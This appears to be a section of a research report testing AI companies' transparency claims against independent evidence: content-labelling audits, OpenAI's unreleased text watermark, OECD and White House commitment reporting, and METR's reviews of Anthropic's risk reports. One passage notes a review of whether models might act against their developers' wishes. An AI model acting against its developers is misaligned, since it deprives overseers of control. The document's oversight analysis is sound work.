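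The BBC's case is also easier for outsiders to check than CBC's. The BBC's programme is public, so viewers can count the captions. CBC altered some details of its case "for privacy and business reasons" and the report never aired in the proposed form, so readers have to rely on CBC's account.

### Sorting the claims

The table sorts nine of the cases by the four kinds of claim. A rule or tool that could exist without anybody using it counts only as policy. A change claim must link a particular decision by the organisation to PAI's framework, so praise for the framework alone does not count. An effect claim must describe a result for people outside the organisation.

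| Case | Policy claim | Practice claim | Change claim: decision credited to the framework | Effect claim | Dates | Numbers | Admitted failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Has built an image classifier | Withdrew its text classifier | – | – | January, July and October 2023 | Over 99% and over 95% accuracy in its own tests | Text classifier was too inaccurate |
| Adobe | Users must not remove credentials | Attaches credentials to all Firefly output | Attaching credentials, with joint credit to its own ethics programme | People can make informed decisions; not measured | 2019, 2022, March 2023 | Nearly 6 billion assets | Platforms may strip credentials |
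| BBC | Editorial guidelines on anonymity | Narration, and a caption with every altered face | Disclosure, though the broadcast came first | Engaging content for viewers; not measured | December 2022 | – | Did not study viewers' understanding |
| CBC | Journalistic standards; later ban on AI likenesses | Refused to use an AI persona | – | – | None for the decision | – | Had no data on whether viewers would be misled |
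| TikTok | Disclosure rule and toggle | – | – | – | – | – | Difficulty drawing the line |
| Synthesia | Consent and moderation rules | Stopped some misleading videos | – | – | – | – | Grey-area content |
| Bumble | Photo verification | – | – | – | 2016 | – | AI makes photos less reliable as proof |
| Meta | – | Changed its AI label | – | – | – | – | Labelled minor edits as AI |
| Microsoft | – | LinkedIn shows C2PA details | – | – | – | – | Wording can change how users read the details |

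The first four rows come from the organisations' full case studies. The other five come from PAI's summaries and analyses and from public remarks by its staff, so a dash in those rows is weaker evidence that the company made no such claim.

Several entries could reasonably be classified differently. TikTok's toggle might count as practice because TikTok built it, but that doesn't show that people use it. CBC did act when it refused the AI persona, but it was applying its own rule. Adobe's claim that the framework contributed to a change is the most debatable. A reader could accept the company's word, but a stricter one would leave that cell empty because of the work Adobe had done since 2019.

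The case studies' claims about what companies do are better than a sceptic might expect. Adobe's and the BBC's are specific enough for an outsider to test, and both apply to every case. The claims that the framework changed what companies do are very weak. Only Adobe and the BBC tied a particular decision to the framework, and in both cases the dates count against that link. None of the four full case studies contains a measured effect on an audience. Voica (2024), in *The Partnership on AI publishes Synthesia's case study on responsible use*, nevertheless told Synthesia's customers that the collection showed how risks "can be mitigated effectively".

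### PAI gave its framework more credit than the companies did

PAI's website has a short summary of each case study, and many readers will see only the summary. In several of these summaries, PAI credited the framework with more than the organisation did in its own case study.

The clearest example is OpenAI. In the summary page *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image*, Partnership on AI wrote that the framework gave OpenAI guidance on responsible disclosure, including being open about limitations, which OpenAI addressed through a phased rollout of the classifier. In the case itself, OpenAI wrote that the framework "did not provide any guidance" on who should have access to the tool, which is the main question in a phased rollout. The benefit OpenAI did mention was that writing the case prompted a helpful look back at its decisions, which is some evidence that reporting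 can be useful to the organisation doing it.

Partnership on AI's (PAI's) summaries of the broadcasters' cases also tend to overstate the framework's role. In the web summary *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees*, PAI wrote that the BBC was able to make its disclosures "by applying the Framework", although the BBC made them before the Framework came out. In *How CBC News decided against using AI*, PAI described the framework as supporting CBC's journalistic standards with AI-specific guidance, but CBC had said that its standards already went well beyond the framework.

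An innocent explanation is that many of the summaries end with a line on what the framework contributed, so someone at PAI had to write one even when it had contributed little. But PAI also had an interest in showing that its framework worked, just as the companies had an interest in looking responsible, so it was not neutral when it summarised its signatories' reports. The financial ties can also grow closer over time. In November 2025, TikTok (2025) announced that it had become a sponsor of PAI, and in the same passage said that it had shared public updates on how it lived up to the framework.

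### How PAI judged the exercise

PAI's staff were fairly candid about the weaknesses of their method. They left the template open partly because this was their first attempt and they wanted to see how organisations would respond, and partly because they were interested in everything from general policy to single disputed images. This made the cases hard to compare, and pushing for more detail took a lot of work without solving the problem. The cases took "enormous effort and time" from PAI and its supporters, and afterwards PAI wanted a way to collect examples without long-form writing. It suggested something like the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI.

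PAI doubted that voluntary commitments alone would get companies to document grey-area decisions. A catalogue of short entries could also help with this. Synthesia's examples show that a company can publish some of these decisions without obvious damage to itself. But a long narrative about one subject has room for only a few, and each could embarrass the company. With a hundred brief entries, readers could at least look for patterns in how a company decides.

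PAI defended the reporting requirement as a partial remedy for the lack of accountability in voluntary frameworks. The requirement worked as far as participation goes, since every supporter eventually submitted a case, whereas fewer than half of the AI Elections Accord's signatories answered the Brennan Center. It also produced some statements that the organisations might not have volunteered, such as the BBC's admission that it had not studied its viewers. But accountability normally means that somebody can object to what is reported. PAI said it hoped to find ways for civil society organisations to press the companies for more specific details in future, which suggests that these groups had no established way to do so in the first round.

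PAI was too generous in calling the collection "in essence, case law for synthetic media". In court, an opponent challenges the facts and a judge decides who was right, whereas in PAI's process the organisation chose the facts, described them and gave its own verdict. The BBC, for example, called its case a success. The comparison works better for the questions the cases raise. CBC asked how creators should allow for the impressions an artificial face gives, and the voice-cloning company Respeecher asked how to disclose a synthetic voice without spoiling a film. A later user of the framework could learn from both questions without trusting either organisation's account of its own conduct.

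The clearest influence may have been the companies' effect on PAI. After the first round, PAI listed changes to consider for the framework, including clearer thresholds for when something is synthetic enough to need a label and advice on consent when the person depicted is dead. The consent question came from cases such as that of D-ID, an AI video company that worked with families to recreate victims of domestic violence on screen. By November 2024, PAI was urging policymakers and practitioners to define what counts as a material use of AI, the problem that Meta and TikTok had both described.

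In 2025 Leibowicz and Cardona recommended regular research into how different groups understand disclosures, evidence that both the BBC and CBC had lacked. They also called for detailed AI-use policies with "regular compliance reports" and internal auditing, and for at least considering third-party verification for high-stakes uses. PAI had ruled out auditing its supporters in 2023, and Leibowicz and Cardona do not name anyone else to do it.

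## Do independent tests and reporting bear those case studies out?

Independent tests support much of what AI developers wrote about marking the content their tools produce. The platforms that are supposed to turn those marks into labels people can see did much worse. Journalists ran most of the tests by posting AI-made images and videos to social media and checking what happened, so the results mainly bear on practice claims. Most of the tests took place one to two years after the companies wrote their case studies, so a bad result can't prove that a case study was false when it came out, and a good one may reflect later work.

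### Posting AI content to see who labels it

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran the largest tests. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It reported in October 2025 that the platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve over time. Claire Leibowicz of Partnership on AI (PAI) told Indicator that the investigation "proves we need rigorous verification". PAI had declined to provide such verification for its own framework.

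Labelling did improve somewhat. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them to the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of the test posts than in October. The table compares the new results with the case study each platform's owner wrote for PAI.

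| Platform | Subject of the owner's case study | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Microsoft: which details of an image's origin to show users | 67% |
| Pinterest | No case study | 67% |
| YouTube | Google: when prominent labels help | About 50% |
| TikTok | A disclosure rule and toggle for creators | About a third |
| Instagram | Meta: labels on images with minor edits | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

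These percentages depend heavily on which generators the reporter used. *AI disclosure on social media*, an article by the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC, reports that LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Google and OpenAI attach C2PA records, which LinkedIn reads, while Meta used an older metadata tag that LinkedIn doesn't read. LinkedIn's score could therefore have ranged from zero, if the reporter had used only Meta's tools, to 100%, if he had left them out. The audit also excluded content from tools that add no signal, so its figures aren't estimates of the share of a platform's AI content that carries a label.

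Pinterest reads both kinds of signal, but it could interpret only OpenAI's version of the C2PA record and missed Google's more complex one. Google could therefore truthfully report that it marks its images, and Pinterest that it reads such marks, even though people on Pinterest saw no label on those images. PAI's case studies are badly suited to revealing this kind of failure because each company describes only its own part of the chain.

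For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made one video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file contained a C2PA record reading "Created using Generative AI". They then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube added a disclosure, which read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. Viewers had to open the video's description to see it. All eight platforms removed the C2PA record from the file. One video can't show how often any one platform does this, but the result across all eight suggests that removing the record was normal at the time.

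The results look worst for Meta. Its case study described creators' complaints that it labelled too much. A year later, Instagram was failing to label most images that were fully synthetic, and in the October audit Meta regularly failed to label content from its own generator. The case study may have been accurate about the complaints, but it would have left readers worried about excessive labelling rather than missing labels. Meta may have overcorrected after the complaints, though nothing in the audits shows this.

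TikTok had asked AI developers for more watermarks and metadata. But when the Post uploaded a video with such metadata, TikTok removed the metadata and showed no label. In Indicator's October audit, TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own tool. A lack of watermarks and metadata was evidently not its only obstacle to labelling. However, TikTok's case study was mostly about asking creators to declare AI content themselves, and the Post tested only automatic labelling because it didn't change the settings. Nobody outside TikTok has published a count of how many creators use the toggle for declaring AI content.

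The closest thing to such a count covers advertisers on Meta's platforms. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports an analysis by Resemble AI of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble flagged about one ad file in eleven as containing AI media, and only two of the flagged files disclosed it. Resemble sells deepfake detection, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, and it relied on detection software without knowing how each ad was made. But even if half the flags were wrong, the disclosure rate would be only about 0.1%.

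Google's case study is harder to test this way. The Post found a discreet note under a harmless video, which is consistent with Google's view that prominent labels belong where deception could do serious harm. The March audit is more of a problem because YouTube left about half the items unlabeled. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data for internal purposes without displaying it. Upload tests can't detect this internal use, which doesn't help viewers.

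Until recently, users who failed to label AI content usually faced no penalty. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), an academic study of social media platforms' rules, found that platforms enforce disclosure mostly through automatic labels and that only a few take further action against users who break the rules. It quoted a Meta help page that told users they did not have to label AI images because Meta would label those its systems detected. On 2 December 2026 Meta announced that users must label realistic AI content and that it will limit the reach of unlabeled content. In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote that whether Meta will enforce this effectively is "another question entirely". The audits are too old to test whether Meta does what it announced.

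### What the files contained

The developers' claims fared better. Adobe had written that it attaches a signed C2PA record to everything its Firefly generator makes. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), researchers inspected files from many generators before posting them to four platforms, and the one Firefly video in their sample contained the record. This supports Adobe's claim but doesn't prove it, since the claim covers billions of assets and Adobe's case study was about images, not video.

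An image from ChatGPT did even better. It carried both a C2PA record and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google, and OpenAI's own checking tool recognised it. Indicator's March audit gives broader support. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item made with OpenAI's tools, so the files almost certainly carried signals that the platforms could read. OpenAI had not claimed this in its case study.

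The Post's test also supported the developers' warnings about metadata. OpenAI and Adobe had both written that metadata is easily lost, and OpenAI had added that it is of little use to consumers unless platforms adopt the standard. Every platform in the test stripped it. A reader in 2024 could have predicted the upload results fairly well from these warnings, which were more informative than the companies' statements about what their labels would achieve.

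OpenAI's caution about detection tools also looks reasonable. In August 2026 Indicator looked for AI developers' own detectors, found them for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), which invited researchers to apply to test its image classifier, gave the error rates missing from the case study. By OpenAI's own measurements, the classifier caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images that weren't AI-generated, but it also flagged 5–10% of images from other companies' generators.

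A claim that covers every file is easy to get wrong, because companies sell several versions of a product. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it stated that all Sora videos contain C2PA metadata. The Post found that the version for software developers added neither the metadata nor the visible watermark. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, one user's post about downloads from the Sora website, reported metadata only in videos without the visible watermark, an option limited to subscribers on the most expensive plan. The post rests on one person's tests, and that user didn't think the gap was very dangerous. But OpenAI's claim about all videos was too broad, and a tester who used only one version could easily have missed this.

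Only a minority of developers marked AI images at all in early 2025. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 19 (38%) and adequate deepfake labelling in four (8%). This survey is a useful check on PAI's collection, because companies that volunteer to write about disclosure are probably not typical of the market. More than a year later, *AI Watermarking* (2026), an overview of the technology and the policy debate, still described the tagging of AI content as "limited but growing" and most common for images.

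Microsoft's case falls between the developers' and the platforms'. Microsoft had described LinkedIn as showing users information from C2PA records. In October 2025, LinkedIn showed nothing for the Post's Sora video, although it had said the year before that it would use the standard to label AI video. By March 2026, it was labelling everything from OpenAI and Google in Indicator's sample. The case study therefore looked misleading in the autumn but broadly accurate by the spring.

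David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI transparency law, told Indicator that the March results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is fair for Instagram, but it goes too far for OpenAI's marking of images or what LinkedIn was doing by then.

### The text watermark that OpenAI left out

The OpenAI case study also allows a closer comparison, because reporters later obtained internal documents about a decision it touched on. That decision concerned text, while the case study was mainly about images.

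In its case study, which Partnership on AI published in March 2024, OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn its text classifier and said it had hired a researcher to work on text watermarking. It also said that in 2023 it had commissioned a poll of 18,000 people in nine countries about the disclosure and detection of AI content. OpenAI didn't report what the researcher had produced or the results of the poll.

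On 4 August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a tool that could reliably detect text written by ChatGPT. The tool relied on a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's choice of words. According to the story's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, staff had debated the project for about two years and the tool had been ready for about one. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one source told the Journal. Gizmodo's *OpenAI afraid to release ChatGPT detection tool that might piss off cheaters* repeats the 99.9% effectiveness figure from the internal documents.

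If those sources were right, OpenAI had a working watermark ready around August 2023, within weeks of withdrawing its inaccurate classifier and about seven months before the case study came out. The case study discussed the classifier but didn't mention the watermark.

The Journal also reported, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that a worldwide survey commissioned in April 2023 found four-to-one support for an AI detection tool. This may well be the poll mentioned in the case study, although neither account confirms it. The Journal described a separate survey of ChatGPT users from the same month, in which 69% believed that detection would lead to false accusations and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. OpenAI did not mention the user survey in the case study.

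OpenAI responded the same day by updating its May blog post. It confirmed that it had developed a text watermark, which it called "highly accurate", and said that it was still considering the method while researching alternatives. Its two main reasons for holding back were that people could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and that the tool might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. It didn't mention the risk of losing users. OpenAI referred readers to the PAI case study for more on its efforts, including watermarking, but all the case study has on the text watermark is one sentence about hiring a researcher.

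There is a reasonable case for OpenAI. PAI's framework covers images, video and audio, so OpenAI had no duty to discuss text. Companies seldom publicise products they may never release. The watermark also did a narrower job than the classifier, which was meant to catch text from many companies' models. Willison argued that adding a watermark is ineffective, because a determined cheat could switch to a model without one, and that it is also a competitive disadvantage. It isn't clear that withholding the tool broke any other promise. Columbia Journalism Review linked it to the White House commitments of 2023, quoting a version about AI-generated "content" in general, but the version OpenAI quoted in its case study covers only "audio or visual content".

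Even so, the omission changes what a reader would conclude about text, a subject OpenAI chose to raise and draw a lesson from. From the case study alone, a reader would infer that OpenAI had tried to make AI text detectable and failed. The Logic told its readers roughly the same thing, writing that OpenAI had pulled its text tool "because it wasn't very good". A reader who also had the Journal's report would conclude that OpenAI had a tool that did well in its own tests and was deciding whether to release it, partly with its users in mind. That reader would see a choice rather than a technical limit. The omission would hardly change a reader's conclusions about DALL·E images, the actual subject of the case.

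Every statement in the passage appears to be true, which makes it a good example of selective disclosure. PAI's staff had praised the passage for its honesty, but they had no way of knowing what was missing. Pressing for more detail would have helped only if they had thought to ask what the researcher had built.

Later evidence makes OpenAI's doubts about the watermark more credible. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the test results OpenAI published when it announced a text watermark on 5 October 2026. The detector was set to flag about 1% of unmarked text by mistake, so a teacher who checked 1,000 honest essays would wrongly suspect about ten students. At that setting, it found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of those twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where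 a writer has less choice of words.

These results are far below 99.9%, and they are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2024 statement that its watermark was effective against paraphrasing. The company may have changed its method, or the earlier figures may have come from long, unedited passages. Either way, readers in 2024 needed the test conditions to judge how well the tool worked, and neither the case study nor the August update included them.

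### What else pushed companies to label

Even when a test confirms that a company labels its content, the company may have done so for reasons other than PAI's framework. Companies faced several other pressures to label content during the same few years. In its case study, OpenAI cited the White House commitments and listed keeping up with what "industry partners" had promised among its goals. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind C2PA, which has its own reasons for wanting members to use the standard. Before the 2024 elections, governments and the public worried about deepfakes, and many of the same companies signed the AI Elections Accord.

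Labelling then became a legal requirement. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains. California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the EU rule, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude’s text*. Companies had known for some time that these rules were coming, so a practice that began before they took effect could still be a response to them. OpenAI added SynthID and a public checking tool for images in May 2026 and extended both to audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Steps taken at that point cannot be attributed to the framework alone or to the law alone.

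OpenAI is turning on its text watermark by default for eligible ChatGPT users in the EU. Elsewhere, the watermark remains off unless a business customer using OpenAI's models in its own software chooses it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents the plan as a response to the AI Act. Because the company and the technology are the same in both places and the main difference is the law, this is strong evidence that the law changed what OpenAI did. It is weaker evidence that voluntary frameworks don't work, since PAI never asked for text watermarks in its framework. Anthropic, which has not written a case study for PAI, also began watermarking its model's text.

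In the image tests, supporters of PAI's framework were not clearly ahead of other companies, as they should be if the framework were the main reason that companies mark and label AI content. Pinterest was not one of the eighteen supporters, yet it labelled the largest share of AI images in October 2025 and tied for first place in March 2026. Meta was a supporter and came last. *Drowning in AI Slop* found C2PA metadata in files from the AI generators Grok and Runway, whose makers had also written no case study for PAI.

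The comparison covers very few companies, and it can't rule out that the framework had a smaller or less direct influence. OpenAI began discussing the origin of images seriously in early 2023, just as PAI launched the framework with OpenAI among its first supporters, so the timing is consistent with some effect. The framework may also have influenced companies that never joined, for example by making C2PA look like the normal choice. In that case, comparing supporters with other companies would understate its effect.

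## What do outsiders find when they check AI developers' own safety reports?

Anyone can test a platform's labels by posting an AI image, but outsiders can't directly check most of what AI developers promise about safety, such as how a company protects its models from theft or what its staff do when a model behaves dangerously. They have had to rely on what companies publish or agree to show them. Some have read the companies' reports closely, and others have scored companies on everything they publish. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has inspected internal evidence at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

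### Reading the answers to the G7 questionnaire

The questionnaire the OECD runs for the G7 has 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk assessment to telling people when they are dealing with AI. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the first 19 organisations to answer it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Meta or Amazon.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the 24 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reports available in late November 2025. Their review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, was published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It also draws on a survey with 110 responses from researchers, companies, public interest groups and policymakers, and on interviews with people who had helped design the HAIP questionnaire or worked for major developers.

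The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, but length was a poor guide to content. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other pages, and some gave a link in place of an answer. A company can edit a linked page after submitting its report, so a reader comparing its answers across years may find that an older one has changed. Under version 2.0 of the questionnaire, which the OECD piloted in 2026, OECD staff check that the links open, but this wouldn't reveal that a company had rewritten the page.

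The largest developers were often the least direct. Bogen and colleagues suggested that companies under intense public scrutiny "may paradoxically provide less granular information", even though they could answer in more detail than most. These companies pointed to their safety policies and system cards (documents describing a model's abilities and test results) but were vague about how the policies worked in practice. This may be innocent, since a company that has already published a long system card has little reason to rewrite it for the OECD. Smaller developers often described their testing in detail but said little about governance, and some used the report partly as advertising.

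The most serious problem for studying practice is that most organisations didn't clearly separate what they had done from what they were planning or trying out. Suppose a company answers, "We use automated monitoring to detect misuse." It may monitor every user, be running a trial on 1% of them, or have only approved the idea last week. A reader can't tell whether the answer describes practice or only policy. Numbers would help, but Bogen and colleagues found few. Organisations described red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or other results.

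The questions were partly to blame, because many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer with a yes and a few general sentences. When asked about privacy, companies tended to reply that they had privacy policies, without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data.

Even detailed, honest answers could be hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Some answered as AI developers and others as users of other companies' models. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. A stricter questionnaire would make comparison easier, but it would probably discourage some of these organisations from taking part.

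According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participants firmly rejected ranking the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. Researchers at the University of Tokyo, who interviewed 11 participating organisations, heard the same objection when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports. The objection is partly right, because a ranking that rewarded good news would place a company that admits a failure below one that hides it. But a ranking could instead reward companies for admitting failures and for giving figures with dates. Participants also had a self-interested reason to object, since some of them would have ranked poorly.

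The OECD's own analysis of the first 20 reports found that watermarks and similar tools were mostly pilot projects at larger firms and adoption remained limited. This roughly agrees with the independent survey of image generators, which found adequate watermarking in 38% of them. Companies' own answers can therefore reveal an industry's weak points, at least when many companies admit to the same one.

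In places, the OECD reported companies' claims as fact. It wrote that organisations "implement multi-layered strategies" to manage risk, although nobody had checked whether they did, and many of the answers didn't separate plans from practice. The OECD had asked for these reports and wanted more companies to submit them. Partnership on AI was in a similar position when it summarised its supporters' case studies, and it made a similar mistake.

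The best evidence that the questionnaire is useful is its effect on the companies that completed it. Several told the OECD that the work had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Bogen and colleagues also reported that preparing the answers could help an organisation find gaps and consolidate its policies. These statements are fairly credible, because a company that reports better communication is admitting that its communication had been lacking. But they come only from organisations that chose to take part and finished, and they are about coordination, which may or may not lead to better safeguards.

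The questionnaire's influence on outsiders is more doubtful, because they can hold a company to its published answers only if some of them read those answers. About half of the survey's respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail, even though they were interested enough in AI governance to answer a survey about it. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the questionnaire had submitted a report.

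### Scoring sixteen companies on the public record

When an answer in one report is vague, readers can look for a better one elsewhere. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this systematically for the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments by the end of 2024. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

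The companies had made eight commitments, many of them vaguely worded. Wang and colleagues broke these into 30 narrower indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. One commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that would let a thief copy it. This became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents gave enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and other outside analysis.

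Wang and colleagues found that the 16 companies met about 53% of the 30 indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator before the whole team settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%. Two people scoring at random, each giving a 1 about half the time, would have agreed on about 50%. The scores are therefore much better than guesswork, but about a quarter depended on discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. It isn't obvious, for example, what a company must do to keep a promise of "advancing privacy".

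A company that scores 0 may still have acted without saying so publicly. Only Anthropic's documents mentioned a programme against insider threats, but it's hard to believe that none of the other 15 companies, which include Google and Microsoft, had one. Suppose half of all companies have such a programme and only one in ten of those writes about it publicly. Out of 100 companies, 50 would score 0 because they had no programme and 45 because they didn't write about theirs. A score of 0 would then lower the chance that a company has a programme only from 50% to about 47%.

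Companies also have a legitimate reason to say little about security, since a detailed account could help someone steal a model's weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this but pointed out that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on model weights. The others could probably have published something without making theft easier.

The companies also promised to encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their systems, for example by paying them a bounty. Half of the companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 34%. A zero is much stronger evidence here because companies have every reason to advertise a bounty, which attracts no reports if nobody hears about it. If Wang and colleagues couldn't find a bounty, the company probably didn't offer one.

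The scores can also be too generous. The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated images and sound. But only eight of the 16 companies made models that produce images or sound, and the others received full marks because they had nothing to mark. The eight that did averaged about 84%. Meta received full marks, but Indicator's upload tests the following year found that its platforms regularly failed to label content from its own generator. Both results could be right, since the commitment was about marking content and Indicator tested whether viewers saw a label. Meta's full marks therefore don't show that people could recognise its AI images.

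Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company also did something that undermined those steps. Meta scored 1 for protecting children because of its partnership with Thorn and another child-safety organisation, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They applied this rule consistently, but it means a company could earn the point for a partnership and lose nothing for the encryption.

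The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. These companies may well do more about safety, but they also have more staff to write about it, and the study can't separate the two. Bogen and colleagues were disappointed that some of the same companies linked to existing documents instead of answering the OECD's questions. Those documents do earn points in a study that searches everything a company has published.

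The scores also don't show that the White House commitments changed anything. When Wang and colleagues used an AI search tool to find further evidence, they asked what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", but the first companies didn't sign until July. A safeguard introduced that March could therefore count towards a promise the company had not yet made. The researchers recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment had changed what they did.

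### Inspecting the evidence behind Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed parts of several of these reports, and what it could see varied greatly between reviews.

In the first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in the report was not enough to establish it. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too crude, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it was persuaded partly by its own tests of the model.

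The miscounted answer was a small error, but the small sample made it matter more. Readers of the report couldn't have found it, because Anthropic had published only a summary of the survey. The METR review also noted that the report relied on other evidence that wasn't public, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of faster progress.

METR's review of another section, on whether models might act against their developers' wishes, was much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, but a favourable review is weaker evidence if the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

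METR's deepest inspection began in August 2026 and concerned whether AI is speeding up the development of AI. If it is, a company could produce dangerous models faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore contains an early warning threshold, which SiliconANGLE quoted as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In its August report, Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached the threshold but was less confident about this than before.

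According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

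Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's best models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

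This ratio depends heavily on the pace in the earlier period. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. But if the earlier period was unusually slow and Anthropic's normal pace was 13.5 points a year, the true acceleration would be only 1.4 times. METR obtained 1.4 when it included models from all developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the tests.

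Inside access also helped METR avoid misleading evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic could have published that figure in a case study without stating anything false about the poll. METR treated the figure as very loose evidence. It doesn't measure how fast the company improves its models, because an employee who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day can still wait a week for the result.

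### Where the public version was more reassuring

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote privately. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

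The public statement was consistent with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". When an estimate is this uncertain, a difference of 0.03 means almost nothing. If the estimate was equally likely to be too high or too low, the true figure had a nearly even chance of being above the threshold. Anthropic had a reason to think the chance was lower, but readers of the public report didn't know how close the estimate was to the threshold.

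METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It disagreed with the company about the warning, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. This is a milder case of selective disclosure than OpenAI's silence about its text watermark, because Anthropic did tell readers that its confidence had fallen. It is also better documented, because METR read the private version of the report with Anthropic's permission rather than relying on leaks.

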